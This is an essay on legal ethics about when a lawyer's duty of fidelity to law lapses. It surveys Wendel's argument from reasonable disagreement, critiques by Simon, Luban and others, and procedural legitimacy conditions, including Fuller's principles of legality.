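# When a Lawyer's Duty of Fidelity to Law Lapses: The Legitimacy Conditions

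## What fidelity to law asks of a lawyer

Fidelity to law is a lawyer's professional duty to treat valid law as a reason to act and to interpret it in good faith, rather than treat it as an obstacle in the client's way. Most accounts of legal ethics contain some duty of this kind. The Cornell law professor W. Bradley Wendel put it at the centre of the lawyer's role in *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) and justified it on political grounds. He argued that law deserves a lawyer's loyalty because it settles conflicts that people could not otherwise settle, and so lets them live together in peace. If lawyers owe fidelity because of the way a society makes and applies its law, they may owe less of it, or none, where a junta issues the law, where part of the population has no voice in it, or where an industry has in effect bought the legislature. To say when the duty stops, one needs to know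 what it contains and what "stops" means, since people use the word in several senses.

### From the client's interests to the client's entitlements

In *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, a history of the field by two of its participants, Luban and Wendel (2017) date the modern philosophical debate to 1975, when the philosopher and civil rights lawyer Richard Wasserstrom asked whether a lawyer's one-sided loyalty to clients can be squared with ordinary morality. Three years later, the law professor William Simon gave the first precise statement of the view that had troubled Wasserstrom. This view, soon called the "standard conception", consists of three principles. Partisanship requires the lawyer to pursue the client's lawful interests with zeal. Neutrality requires her to take no side on the moral merits of what the client wants. Nonaccountability means that if she has followed the first two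 principles, nobody may blame her for the wrong that the client did with her help.

Scholars have disagreed over the wording, and Ted Schneyer denied that there was anything standard about it. Working lawyers still seem to recognise it. In *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers*, Wendel bets that nine out of ten American lawyers would sum up their role as "zealous advocacy within the bounds of the law", a phrase the American Bar Association dropped from its enforceable rules in 1983. Lawyers also love to quote Lord Brougham, who defended Caroline of Brunswick against charges of adultery and declared that an advocate knows only one person in all the world, his client.

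The Dalkon Shield litigation, which Luban and Wendel retell, shows what the standard conception can excuse. The Shield was an intrauterine contraceptive that caused infections and sterilised thousands of women. When the women sued, the manufacturer's lawyers suggested that the plaintiffs' sexual and hygienic habits might explain the infections. In pre-trial questioning they asked the women about anal sex, how they wiped themselves, and the names and addresses of their sexual partners. The judge allowed the questions as relevant to causation. Many women dropped their cases, as the company had hoped. Under the standard conception, the lawyers did their job because they used lawful means to serve the client's interest in facing fewer plaintiffs, and the women's humiliation does not count against them.

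Wendel keeps much of this structure but changes what the lawyer is loyal to. She serves the client's legal entitlements, meaning what the law actually gives the client, rather than the client's interests, meaning whatever the client would like to get, as the standard conception holds. The two usually coincide, but in the Dalkon Shield case they differed. The company was entitled to evidence about what had caused the infections, but it was not entitled to frighten women out of court, even though doing so was in its interest. A lawyer who asked the causation questions in order to frighten them was therefore using a legal procedure to get something the law had never granted. This criticism doesn't depend on the questioning being cruel, though it plainly was. Defence counsel could answer that the judge's ruling gave them the entitlement. The argument would then be about the law of evidence and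 the purpose of pre-trial questioning, which lawyers know how to debate.

In his later paper, Wendel describes the limit as internal to the lawyer's loyalty. An ordinary agent takes orders from a principal and has a separate duty not to break the law. A lawyer's power to act for a client comes from the client's legal entitlement, so it ends where that entitlement ends. A lawyer who refuses to go further has not betrayed the client for the sake of the public, because her loyalty never extended past that point. This account is attractive, but it makes the question of legitimacy more important, because if the law grants the lawyer's powers as well as limiting them, a defect in the law's claim to respect is a defect in the whole role.

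### The component duties

Fidelity to law consists of several duties, and American professional rules contain most of them in some form. The American Bar Association drafts model rules, which are not binding until a state adopts them. The Kansas Supreme Court has adopted them as the *Kansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), under which a violation is grounds for discipline.

Most plainly, fidelity to law requires lawyers to obey the law themselves. The preamble in the American Bar Association's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* extends this duty beyond legal practice to a lawyer's business and personal affairs. A lawyer who commits fraud while running a shop faces discipline even if no client was involved.

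A lawyer must also not help clients break the law. Under Model Rule 1.2(d) she may not advise a client to engage in conduct that she knows to be criminal or fraudulent, or assist in it. How far the duty reaches depends on where she practises. New York's version has "illegal" where the model has "criminal", according to New York Legal Ethics, a website on that state's rules. The State Bar of California's *Rule 1.2.1 Advising or Assisting the Violation of Law* (2018) covers the violation of any law, rule or ruling of a tribunal, so helping with a purely civil breach can be misconduct there. Florida's rule also covers a lawyer who should have known, according to the state-by-state chart in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021). Where state and federal law conflict, even a willing lawyer may have to ask which one she is supposed to be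 faithful to. According to the same chart, Alaska lets lawyers assist clients with marijuana business that state law authorises, provided they also advise on federal law where the two conflict, and Connecticut, Hawaii and Illinois have similar but more general clauses.

Both the model rule and the California rule allow lawyers to challenge a law. They may explain the legal consequences of any plan and help a client make a good-faith effort to find out whether a law is valid or what it means. A lawyer can therefore be faithful to the law, in the relevant sense, while suing to have a statute struck down, but not while helping a client evade it.

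Reading the law in good faith is a separate duty, and the one Wendel's account emphasizes most. A lawyer can fail in it without disobeying anything. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, lawyers in the US government wrote more than half a dozen secret opinions approving torture by the CIA and other violations of international law. Luban and Wendel call the opinions legally unsound and some of them absurd. They say the lawyers misunderstood their role, thinking they owed the president and the agency the answers their clients wanted. The memos can be condemned because torture is evil, but legal ethics adds the distinct objection that the lawyers distorted the law to permit what the client had already decided to do. An advocate in open court has more room for a strained reading because an opponent will attack it and a judge will rule on it, whereas a secret opinion has no opponent to challenge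 it.

The duty to be truthful to courts is more exact. Under the Missouri Supreme Court's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985), a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or offer evidence she knows to be false. She must also disclose a binding precedent that hurts her client if the other side has missed it. In 1966 Monroe Freedman, a champion of criminal defence lawyers, argued that confidentiality and competent representation should take priority when they conflict with candour, and that counsel should therefore let a client testify falsely. Warren Burger, then a federal appeals judge, and two other judges filed disciplinary grievances against him. Twenty years later Burger, by then Chief Justice, wrote the Supreme Court's unanimous opinion in *Nix v. Whiteside*, which held that a lawyer who threatens to report his client's perjury does not violate the client's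 right to counsel.

Finally, fidelity to law requires a lawyer to counsel compliance. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Advisor* (1985) requires independent judgment and candid advice, including advice the client would rather not hear. Wendel goes further and gives the lawyer an affirmative duty to make sure that the client's plan has adequate support in law. He compares this to gatekeeping, but his gatekeeper keeps the client's arrangements within the law by the way she does her work, not by threatening to blow the whistle.

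One of these duties can lapse while others remain. For example, a lawyer might owe no fidelity to a particular decree but still have a duty to be truthful to an honest judge who has to apply it.

### Validity, justice, legitimacy and authority

Arguments about whether fidelity binds depend mostly on four terms that people confuse in ordinary speech. Suppose an elected parliament votes, after open debate, to end housing benefit for everyone under twenty-five. Both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it, as the constitution prescribes. The statute has legal validity because parliament made it in the way the legal system itself recognises. If one chamber had never voted, the statute would be invalid even if it were wise policy.

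Suppose the statute leaves eighteen-year-olds who have just come out of state care with nowhere to sleep, and that this is unjust. Correct procedure cannot make the statute just, because justice concerns what it does to people. But opponents of the bill could speak, campaign and vote against it, and they can try to repeal it next year. That gives even someone who hates the statute some reason to respect it as the community's decision. Legitimacy is the property that makes a law, or a whole legal order, deserve respect from those who think its content unjust. If a colonel who had seized power the week before issued the same text, courts under his control would treat it as valid. His version would be as unjust as parliament's, but its claim to respect would be much weaker, or missing.

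Authority is a justified power to create obligations for others. If parliament has it, the benefits officer must now stop the payments, and the young person's lawyer must not invent a birth date. Dagger (2018), in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law*, adds two features that philosophers commonly attribute to this power. The obligation depends only on the directive's source, not its content. The directive is also meant to displace a person's other reasons, although most philosophers allow that the resulting duty can be defeated. Mere power has neither feature, and a regime that rules by terror can make people comply without obligating them.

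Not all writers use the words this way. Dagger himself uses "legitimate" only to add that an authority is morally justified as well as effective. The philosopher David Estlund reserves "legitimacy" for the morally permitted use of coercion. The difference matters because some theorists think a state can be justified in using force on people who have no general duty to obey it. Robert Ladenson, for example, modelled the right to rule on the right of self-defence. A state with only that right might be entitled to evict the eighteen-year-old, but it would not follow that her lawyer had a duty of fidelity to the statute.

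The sceptic A. John Simmons goes further and holds that every attempt to show a general duty to obey the law has failed, even for citizens of a reasonably just state. A lawyer's position may be different, since she applied for a licence and took an oath, and such acts can create new obligations. But how far an oath binds her depends on what it is an oath to serve. A man who has sworn to keep the books of a protection racket has little duty to keep them well. The legitimacy of the legal system therefore still affects what a lawyer owes it, even if she has sworn to serve it.

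### Never arose, lapsed, outweighed

"The duty no longer binds" can mean that the duty never arose, that it has lapsed, or that something stronger outweighs it. Confidentiality, a more familiar duty, illustrates all three. Suppose a factory owner knows that his buried solvent is leaking into a village well. If he mentions this to a lawyer he happens to sit beside on a train, with no thought of hiring her, she has no professional duty to keep it secret, because under the American Bar Association's model rules the duty arises, at the earliest, when a lawyer agrees to consider taking someone on. If he is her client and gives informed consent for her to tell the health authority, her duty lapses for that disclosure. If he refuses, and she tells the authority because villagers will otherwise die, the model rules permit it, but it is natural to think that the duty was still in force and that something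 stronger outweighed it.

The wording of the rule suggests that a lawyer's duty of confidentiality still has force when she discloses information to prevent a death, because she may reveal only what she reasonably believes necessary. She can report the well, for example, but not the owner's tax troubles. One might object that the exception is written into the rule, so the duty never covered the case, but then the duty would not limit what she discloses.

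The difference between an outweighed duty and a lapsed one also matters for fidelity to law. Suppose that in January, with her eighteen-year-old client sleeping outdoors, the lawyer gives the benefits tribunal a false date of birth. Suppose too, as many lawyers would deny, that the danger to the client was grave enough to justify this under parliament's statute. Her duty of candour was then outweighed, but she still deceived a tribunal that was entitled to the truth from her. It makes sense for her to regret that, and she should make amends, perhaps by correcting the record once the client is safe or by accepting the penalty without complaint. She should also have looked first for an honest way to get the client indoors. Now suppose she tells the same lie to the colonel's tribunal, and that her duty of fidelity lapsed when the colonel took over the courts. She may have other reasons for care,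 such as the danger to her client if the lie is discovered. But she owes the tribunal no correction or apology, and she did not have to try honest routes first for its sake.

Wendel recognises a remainder of this kind in the opposite case, where a lawyer's fidelity to law harms someone else. The harm still matters morally, as what philosophers call a moral remainder, and he suggests that lawyers might atone for it by working for law reform. Luban (2012), in *Misplaced Fidelity*, a review of Wendel's book, doubts that law reform can atone for it. The doubt seems fair, since a better statute ten years later may do nothing for the person who was harmed. But their disagreement makes sense only if a moral claim can be outweighed and still leave an obligation behind.

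The two pleas also differ in what a lawyer has to show. A lawyer who pleads that fidelity was outweighed has to show this only for one client's circumstances, and the next case must be weighed afresh. The plea that fidelity has lapsed requires a defect in the law or the institutions behind it, and it applies to every case in which they have the same defect. The professional rules give little help with this second plea. The American Bar Association's rules refer to "a constitutional democracy" and "an open society", and seem to have been written for lawyers practising in one. Wendel's account derives the duty from the character of the legal order, so it cannot take such a society for granted, and this raises the question of what must be true of a legal order for the duty to exist.

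## The argument from reasonable disagreement

Wendel derives the duty of fidelity from a problem that every society has. People need common rules, but they keep disagreeing about what the rules should be, even when everyone reasons well. Fair procedures can settle the matter for the time being, but a settlement lasts only if people do not reopen it whenever they think the result is morally wrong. Lawyers are in the best position to reopen it because they tell everyone else how the law applies to them, so they have a special duty not to. Critics have attacked several steps of this argument, and some steps may hold in a given country while others fail.

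### From disagreement to settlement

Product liability shows why people need common rules even when they cannot agree on them. Luban and Wendel point out that reasonable people differ over how much a manufacturer owes the users of its products. But a medical device company has to know its liability before it builds a factory, and patients have to know what they can claim. Without a rule, fewer useful devices reach the market. Several different rules would work, and almost any of them would be better than none.

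The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls this situation the circumstances of politics. *The Limits of Positivist Legal Ethics* (Wendel 2017) quotes his definition, in which the members of a group feel the need for a common framework, decision or course of action, even though they disagree about what it should be. The group needs a procedure for choosing only when both conditions hold, because otherwise its members could go their own ways or do what they already agreed on. The losers usually can't leave the way a dissatisfied customer can change shops. A citizen who dislikes the tax code mostly has to stay and live under it.

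Intelligent people acting in good faith can disagree in this way. Wendel (2021), in *Pluralism, Polarization, and the Common Good*, explains why by drawing on what the political philosopher John Rawls called the burdens of judgment. The evidence on most public questions is complicated and conflicting. People who agree on what matters may still give it different weight. Concepts such as fairness are vague in borderline cases, people have learned different things from their lives, and no single law can serve every genuine human good. All of this applies to the statute that ended housing benefit for everyone under twenty-five. Economists could dispute whether it would push young adults into work. Two voters who accepted the same forecast could differ over how much hardship the savings justify, and a woman who grew up in care would probably see the question differently from a man who paid his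 own rent at nineteen by working nights.

Wendel allows that some moral demands bind everyone, so the argument does not make morality a matter of taste. He also allows that people can reasonably disagree only about questions those demands leave open. The argument therefore does not cover a dispute over whether to enslave a minority, because one side of that dispute is not reasonable.

Rawls hoped that citizens could justify at least the fundamentals of their constitution to one another by reasons that all of them could accept, but he did not ask this of ordinary legislation. Wendel extends the ideal to everyday questions and finds that people cannot meet it, because they still disagree after giving their best reasons. They may still agree on a procedure. Someone who thinks the housing statute wrong can accept that an open debate and a vote were a reasonable way to decide, and can treat the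 outcome as "for the moment reasonable", a phrase Wendel borrows from Rawls. Wendel has legislatures and administrative agencies in mind as much as courts.

### What a settlement excludes

If one benefits officer may go on paying because he thinks the statute unjust, and his colleague may stop paying twenty-six-year-olds because she thinks it too generous, parliament has settled nothing. To explain what each officer has to give up, Wendel uses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. People usually decide what to do by weighing the reasons for and against it. An exclusionary reason removes some of those reasons from the weighing rather than outweighing them.

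Raz gives the example of a dispute that the parties submit to an arbitrator. Suppose two neighbours cannot agree who should pay for a collapsed wall. The arbitrator hears their arguments about whose tree roots loosened it and who neglected the repairs, then orders one neighbour to pay. If he goes back over the same arguments, finds that they still favour him and refuses to pay, he is acting as if nobody had decided anything. In *Authoritarian Legal Ethics* (2012), a review of Wendel's book, Simon says that Wendel understands the whole legal system on this model. On this view, someone who disregards a valid law because it is unjust has missed the point of law, just as someone who disregards a valid award because it is mistaken has missed the point of arbitration. Simon quotes Wendel's description of authority as "replacing what would otherwise be reasons for action". The losing neighbour may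 therefore think the award wrong and say so, but he must still pay.

For a lawyer, the excluded reasons can be strong. One case in *The Limits of Positivist Legal Ethics* is *Zabella v. Pakel*, a 1957 federal appeal. Pakel, who was well off, owed money to an old friend and employee, and pleaded that the claim had come too late. The judges felt they had to allow the defence, but made clear that they thought him a scoundrel who ought to pay. On Wendel's account, Pakel's lawyer should raise the defence if he wants it, whatever she thinks of him. The legislature has already decided how long a creditor may wait, and it must have known that some debtors like Pakel would benefit.

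The comparison with arbitration is weak in one respect, because the neighbours chose their arbitrator, whereas hardly anyone has chosen to live under a parliament. Wendel therefore cannot rely on consent and has to base the law's authority on the fairness of the procedure. The example also suggests how an exclusionary reason can fail. The award replaces the neighbours' arguments because the arbitrator has heard and weighed them. If the loser discovers that the other side bribed the arbitrator, the award no longer reflects anything he said, and it would be odd to tell him that he may not act on his own view of the wall.

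### The oligarchy of lawyers

So far the argument applies to everyone. Wendel thinks it applies with special force to lawyers, and he takes his reason from Waldron's account of how law governs. A legal system relies on people to understand its rules and apply them to their own conduct, rather than driving them as a farmer drives cows with a cattle prod. People therefore need to know what the rules require, and often a lawyer has to tell them. Waldron mentions lawyers only in passing, as professional detectors of public norms. Wendel thinks the point is fundamental to legal ethics and describes the relationship between lawyer and client as a means of governance. Most people who learn what a statute requires learn it from a lawyer's advice, long before any judge considers the statute. If that advice departs from the statute, the lawyer has in effect changed the law for that client, usually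 without anyone else knowing.

Wasserstrom warned in his 1975 paper that if lawyers put their private views of what the law should permit in place of the legislature's, the result would be a surreptitious shift "from a democracy to an oligarchy of lawyers". Stephen Pepper later used the phrase in his defence of the morally neutral lawyer. According to *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, Pepper argues that legislatures, courts and agencies answer to the public in ways that an individual lawyer does not. He concludes that a lawyer who turns down lawful work on moral grounds overrides them and denies her client access to justice.

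Wendel tests the objection on a case that Simon invented about a union at Stanford University. The university's workers had their own local union, which merged with a larger one covering several employers. The merger failed, and the larger union purported to hand the right to bargain back to the old local. The university could have insisted, with a respectable legal argument, that the handover was invalid until the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, had held a new vote. A vote would also have been very slow and expensive for the union.

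Simon concluded that the university's lawyer should not demand the vote. The union had been careless, but this had hurt nobody, the workers were returning to a structure they knew, and there was no sign that they objected. Wendel answers that the parties disagree about much more than the vote. The university believes that the union prefers staging fights to helping its members, while the union believes that management wants to deal with hourly workers as it pleases. Informed people can reasonably take either side. If the lawyer has to do whatever justice requires, she must take a side too, and her client is then bound by her view of labour relations as well as by labour law. Wendel imagines the university's president telling her that he does not care what she thinks about the justice of an election, and asking what the law permits. She is free to advise him against demanding one. But she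 goes too far if she refuses to act or, worse, tells him that the law forbids what it allows.

The example is less favourable to Wendel than he suggests. One lawyer's refusal does not create an oligarchy if the president can hire another, and Luban and Wendel accept that a lawyer may occasionally turn a client away on moral grounds. The union would also think that the university was demanding a vote only to drain the union's resources. If the union is right, Wendel's distinction between entitlements and interests counts against the university's lawyer, as it did against the Dalkon Shield lawyers. She would have to ask what certification votes are for, as Simon did, to find out what her client is entitled to. Wendel and Simon then disagree partly about how much a lawyer may read into the purposes of a statute, which is a narrower question than whether she should pursue justice.

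Wasserstrom's sentence describes a shift away from democracy, so he also assumes that the law is made democratically. If a colonel makes the law, lawyers who quietly bend it may be wrong to do so, but they take power from the colonel rather than from voters.

### A modus vivendi

In his 2021 essay, Wendel gives the argument a more modest form, which he calls a modus vivendi, a working arrangement between people who disagree on fundamentals. Rawls thought such an arrangement too much like a truce to be the foundation of a political community. He wanted citizens to support their constitution for reasons they could endorse from within their own moral outlooks. Wendel replies that the burdens of judgment may make this unattainable. He sees room between an ideal arrangement and an unacceptable one, and places legal ethics there.

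He argues against what he calls the wise-counsellor conception, on which a good lawyer looks after the public interest as well as her client. He claims that the wise counsellor can be weaker than the lawyer who sticks to the law. During Donald Trump's first term as president, the Justice Department adopted a "zero tolerance" policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the southern border without authorisation, and officials separated children from the adults being prosecuted. Suppose a mid-level government lawyer objected that this was against the public interest. Her superiors could answer that the voters had elected a president who promised to restrict immigration, and that it was up to him to decide what the public interest was. If she relied on positive law instead, she could cite the *Flores* settlement, an agreement in a federal lawsuit about the treatment of migrant children, which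 Congress later wrote partly into statute. She could argue that the question of whether officials could separate families was already settled under that agreement, and the president has no comparable freedom to redefine a court's decree.

Wendel says only that this might have worked. It also helps his argument that the *Flores* settlement existed, since a lawyer without it would have had to rely on something else. He is similarly careful about his other example, Attorney General William Barr's refusal to support Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Wendel credits the legal profession's respect for law and facts but admits that Barr may have been acting as a politician. The Republican leader in the Senate feared that talk of fraud would keep voters at home in two Georgia run-off elections.

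A modus vivendi lowers the standard that law has to meet before it deserves respect. Daniel Markovits, a law professor who also grounds legal ethics in legitimacy, sets a higher one. He agrees that law has authority because it sustains collective government among people with incompatible interests and commitments, but he puts more weight on citizens' participation, their solidarity with one another and their sense that political outcomes belong to them. He also requires legitimacy at what he calls the retail level, where officials apply a law to one person's circumstances. There the parties to a dispute must stop seeing themselves merely as holders of opposed positions and become joint authors of its resolution. The lawyer helps by exercising "negative capability", a term he takes from the poet John Keats. She sets her own judgment aside and gives her client's case a voice. On his account,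 an eighteen-year-old who lost her housing benefit after a hearing conducted this way would come to regard the decision as partly her own.

Wendel finds this much too demanding, because a law is no less legitimate when people resent it and go along with it grudgingly. He adds that in a society as polarised as the United States, Markovits's standard would deny legitimacy to a wide range of existing law. That point will not persuade anyone who suspects that much existing law is illegitimate. The circumstances of politics provide a better reason for siding with Wendel. People need a procedure because they disagree, and a standard that requires the losers to feel like authors of the result comes close to requiring that the disagreement disappear.

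### Whether law is for settling conflict

Simon rejects the view behind this argument, that people set up legal systems mainly to resolve conflict. He observes that law sometimes creates conflict. By custom in early modern England, herders grazed their animals on the fields after harvest, and merchants limited price increases during shortages. New legal rules abolished these practices to give owners and merchants more control, and protests followed. In the American South, civil rights law overturned a settled social order because that order subordinated Black people. Simon thinks that people want peace from law, but also fairness, respect, autonomy and efficiency, and that they disagree about what counts as peace and how much to sacrifice for it.

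A defender of Wendel could reply that settling a question is different from preventing conflict. The ban on segregated lunch counters provoked years of conflict, but it gave one public answer to a question that divided the country, and a Black customer could appeal to it. Wendel's book describes settlement roughly this way, as a shared social position that replaces citizens' contested beliefs. The reply is good, but it makes how a society arrives at its answer matter more. The rules that ended the grazing customs were also a public answer, and they came from institutions in which the herders had almost no say.

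Simon's other objection is that Wendel treats a question of fact as a matter of logic. Wendel fears that if people see others disobeying the law on moral grounds, they will become less willing to obey it themselves. Simon says there is no evidence for this. Most American drivers exceed the speed limit moderately, the police tolerate it, and traffic flows better. Disregard for the marijuana laws does not seem to have led people to disregard other laws. When New York required proof of fault for a divorce, lawyers presented perjured evidence for couples who both wanted one. Wendel condemns those lawyers, but Simon thinks they brought the law closer to what most people believed, and he knows of no sign that the practice encouraged other illegality. He concedes that in some societies, such as Weimar Germany, principled disrespect for authority has accompanied intolerable disorder.

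Simon's most extreme case is hypothetical, though he cites a report of similar prosecutions in Idaho. In the 1970s, a few states still make sex between unmarried adults a crime. Hardly anyone enforces these laws, but one county prosecutor occasionally charges pregnant unmarried women, all of them women of colour who have sought public health care for people on low incomes. A lawyer's client faces this charge, and a constitutional defence would almost certainly fail. She will be acquitted if she and the father falsely swear that they had sex only in another state. Wendel holds that the rule against perjury excludes any weighing. Simon holds that fidelity to law can itself require weighing, because privacy, equal treatment and fair enforcement are legal principles too. In this case, he argues, those principles might favour letting the client lie.

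Simon is right that Wendel has little evidence, but his own examples do not prove much either. The police can decide how much speeding to allow because everyone can see it, whereas perjury works only while the court does not know about it. Wendel accepts that lawyers may assist open civil disobedience like the civil rights movement's, and he objects mainly to secret disobedience, which nobody can hold to account. Simon would treat secrecy as one drawback among others. He also tells lawyers to concentrate on the direct consequences of their actions, unless they have a particular reason to expect wider damage, because nobody knows enough about the indirect ones. But that lack of knowledge is a poor reason to leave the risk of indirect harm out of the decision.

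More importantly, the argument rests only partly on a forecast of disorder. Suppose the lawyer in the housing case gives the tribunal a false birth date, nobody finds out, and the legal system carries on as before. The people who voted for the statute still have a complaint against her, as do those who campaigned against it lawfully and lost, because she has given her own opinion more weight than theirs. This is Wasserstrom's point about oligarchy. It doesn't depend on statistics, but it does assume a procedure in which other people really had a say. The women in Simon's county may have had very little say, which would weaken the complaint against their lawyer.

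### Luban's dilemma

In his review of Wendel's book, David Luban challenges the idea of exclusion itself. If Wendel says that law gives lawyers truly exclusionary reasons, meaning reasons not to act on certain other reasons, he has assumed what he needed to prove, since his critics deny that law can exclude moral considerations. If he says that the reasons are merely very strong, lawyers must still weigh moral considerations against the law, and the distinction between ordinary and exclusionary reasons makes no difference.

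Wendel holds that a lawyer's obligations are presumptive rather than conclusive. In their joint history, Luban and Wendel describe this as setting a high bar for opting out of the role's requirements. They mention Mortimer and Sanford Kadish's well-known test, which lets people depart from a role's rules when that is the best way to serve the role's own ends. Under this test, a lawyer might break a rule to protect the legal system, but not to change housing policy. According to Simon, Wendel also thinks the presumption fails in a fundamentally unjust society such as Nazi Germany, though Simon complains that Wendel applies the test of fundamental injustice only to whole societies.

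The joint history concedes that, even with a high bar, a critic may agree that settling disagreements is good and still doubt that it is good enough to exclude moral reasons. Raz's theory does not resolve this doubt. It holds that law by its nature claims authority, which leaves open whether people would do well to grant it.

A presumption sounds much like the collapse that Luban predicts, but there may be a way to avoid it. The strength of a reason is distinct from how much it excludes. The arbitrator's award excludes the losing neighbour's arguments about the wall, however good they are, but he can still consider that if he pays today he cannot buy his daughter's medicine, because this doesn't reopen the dispute. Similarly, the housing statute might exclude a lawyer's opinions about housing policy but leave her free to consider an immediate danger to someone's life. Luban could fairly answer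 that somebody still has to decide which considerations the law excludes, and that it is hard to see how to do so without moral judgment.

Wendel has also questioned whether anyone could practise law the way his critics want. An emergency room doctor cannot work in constant anguish for every patient, and a lawyer cannot conduct a moral inquiry into every client and every motion. This supports a habit of setting moral questions aside in ordinary cases, but it gives a lawyer no reason to do so when a case is plainly out of the ordinary.

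Other critics argue that because no rule can determine its own application, a lawyer has to choose how to read it, and in choosing she seems to fall back on the moral views that the law was supposed to replace. *The Limits of Positivist Legal Ethics* gives the example of Michael Hayden, a senior intelligence official who defended the US government's warrantless wiretapping after the September 11 attacks. He said, in football terms, that his spikes would have chalk on them because he meant to play right up to the line. But what the agencies were entitled to do depended in large part on how aggressively their lawyers read the law. Wendel answers by appealing to the values behind the rule of law, which he understands as a practice of giving reasons based on norms that a society has established in the name of the political community. This gives a lawyer some guidance even where the text doesn't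 settle the question, because she has to defend her reading by those norms and not by what she or her client would like. The answer depends on whether the norms really are the community's, since a colonel ruling by decree can also claim to act in the name of the people.

### Where legitimacy enters

The colonel's housing decree shows that the legitimacy conditions enter the argument through the requirement of fair procedures. Under his rule, people still need common rules, and they still disagree about housing for the reasons Rawls listed. His decree settles the matter for practical purposes, perhaps faster than a vote would, and it too would fail to do so if lawyers reopened the matter. If any settlement were enough, lawyers would owe the decree the same fidelity as parliament's statute. Wendel avoids that conclusion only because he requires the settlement to come from fair procedures, or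 at least "tolerably fair" ones, however that standard is defined.

Without this premise, it is also hard to explain why a lawyer's duty is moral as well as legal. Alice Woolley, in *Is Positivist Legal Ethics an Oxymoron?*, argues that theories like Wendel's identify legal duties rather than moral ones. The colonel's bar association could also impose legal duties and discipline lawyers who broke them. Wendel needs to explain why a lawyer has a moral reason to respect such duties in one country but not in the other, and his explanation is the legitimacy of the law behind them.

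The premise has to cover the application of law as well as its making. Daniel Bibb, a prosecutor in Manhattan, spent two years investigating a case and concluded that the defendants were innocent. His superiors told him to go ahead, and he deliberately helped the defence. Wendel criticises him for disrespecting the legal system, since the decision belonged to his superiors. But Simon notes that Wendel makes Bibb's duty to defer depend partly on whether they had decided in good faith and on the relevant information, and Bibb said that they had not. The dispute was about whether his superiors had really exercised the judgment to which he was supposed to defer, and nobody objected to the criminal statute they were applying.

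The burdens of judgment that divide people over housing benefit also divide them over the fairness of voting systems, campaign money and the powers of courts. A lawyer who decides that a procedure was too unfair to bind her is therefore relying on a contested judgment, and Wendel wanted to keep such judgments out of her work. If she may never make one, the colonel's lawyers owe him fidelity after all, but if she may do so whenever she likes, parliament's settlement is no safer than it was before. How far Wendel can escape this difficulty depends on how much fairness his argument requires, and on whether people who disagree about nearly everything else could still recognise when that much is missing.

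## What makes lawmaking fair enough, and whether it must be democratic

Wendel asks for "rough equality" among the people who take part and procedures that are "tolerably fair" rather than perfect. He thinks that citizens who agree on little else can agree that their procedures meet this standard. But a lawyer can't apply either phrase without knowing what would fail it. At the start of his book, Wendel says more fully that a procedure must let people put competing positions, and must treat them with as much equality of respect as is compatible with reaching a moderately stable, provisional settlement. We can draw five requirements from that statement and the argument behind it. None of them explicitly requires an election, so it is an open question whether an unelected government could meet them.

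### Five requirements

People who oppose a rule must be able to put their case before the decision, to those who will make it, without risking punishment. The arbitrator's award could replace the neighbours' arguments because he had listened to them, and the same holds for a statute. The test is whether opponents had the text in time to object, somewhere to object, and some sign, such as a debate or a written answer, that the lawmakers had considered the objection. The colonel's housing decree fails this test, and so does a statute that a parliament passes at two in the morning from a text its members have not seen. But the right to a hearing does not entitle opponents to win, so those who lose every vote have no complaint of this kind.

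Equal respect is harder to test, because every procedure that produces decisions treats people unequally somewhere. A speaker cuts off debate, a minister drafts the bill, and a few hundred members vote on behalf of millions. Requiring everyone's agreement would let one person block what everyone else wants, as Kim (2023) points out in *Reimagining the Lawyer's Duty to Uphold the Rule of Law*, even though it might look more respectful. Wendel's wording suggests asking whether people could remove a given inequality and still reach decisions that last. A time limit on speeches passes this test, but extra votes for landowners fail it, since many countries have abolished them and still pass laws. The comparison with other countries matters because a general can always claim that his own is too unstable to give more people a say.

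A settlement also has to be public and last long enough for people to plan around it. A manufacturer cannot price a medical device under a liability rule that the ministry has not published, or one that changes every month. A rule meets this condition if someone affected could have found it before she acted and could expect it to last about as long as her plans. Dagger notes that even on the traditional account of legal authority, under which a law binds whatever its content, directives that are secret or impossible to obey are an exception.

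Officials must then apply the rule they announced. If parliament ends housing benefit for people under twenty-five, but benefits officers quietly go on paying the children of party members, the officers are applying a rule that nobody debated. Because a single mistaken ruling proves little, one compares the text with what officials do over a series of cases. One also asks whether a person who thinks an officer has misapplied the rule can appeal to someone independent.

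Finally, Wendel can ask a defeated minority to treat the outcome as reasonable for the moment only if they have some prospect of changing it later. They need a lawful way to do so that they can use without losing their jobs or their liberty. A party that wins an election and then abolishes the next one violates this condition. The condition doesn't rule out every permanent clause, however. The German constitution forbids amendments that touch its guarantee of human dignity, and that guarantee arguably protects people's standing to take part in later decisions. A formal power of repeal isn't always enough to meet the condition. In the case of the pregnant women charged under an old fornication statute, Simon suggests that the statute may have survived through legislative inertia, low visibility and the political weakness of the people it was used against. The legislature could have repealed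 it in any session, but the women had no realistic chance of bringing that about.

All five requirements are matters of degree, and the last one is in tension with stability, since a rule that is easy to change is harder to rely on.

### Fuller's eight principles

The requirements about publicity, stability and official conduct have a longer history. Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, set out eight principles of legality in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Lawmakers must govern by general rules instead of deciding each case as it comes. They must publish the rules, write them clearly, and apply them only to future conduct. The rules must not contradict one another, demand the impossible, or change too often for people to keep up. Officials must act in line with the rules they have declared.

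Fuller thought this last principle, which he called congruence, was the most complex. Dyzenhaus, in *The Legal Experience of Injustice*, explains that it includes a person's right to have an impartial and independent official, such as a judge, decide whether the government has kept within the law. Fuller held that a system that failed completely in any one of the eight principles would not be a legal system at all, just as a void contract is a contract only in name. He saw no rational ground for a moral duty to obey a rule that officials keep secret or make after the event. Secret rules also create a practical problem for a lawyer, who can't advise clients to comply with them without being able to read them.

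A government can satisfy all eight principles without giving most people any part in making the rules. The colonel would satisfy them by publishing his housing decree in advance, writing it clearly and leaving honest judges to apply it. Kim names apartheid South Africa, East Germany and colonial India as oppressive regimes that could coexist with formal legality. The principles don't address who gets a say in lawmaking, so they give no ground for objecting to the American states that kept Black citizens from voting before the mid-1960s.

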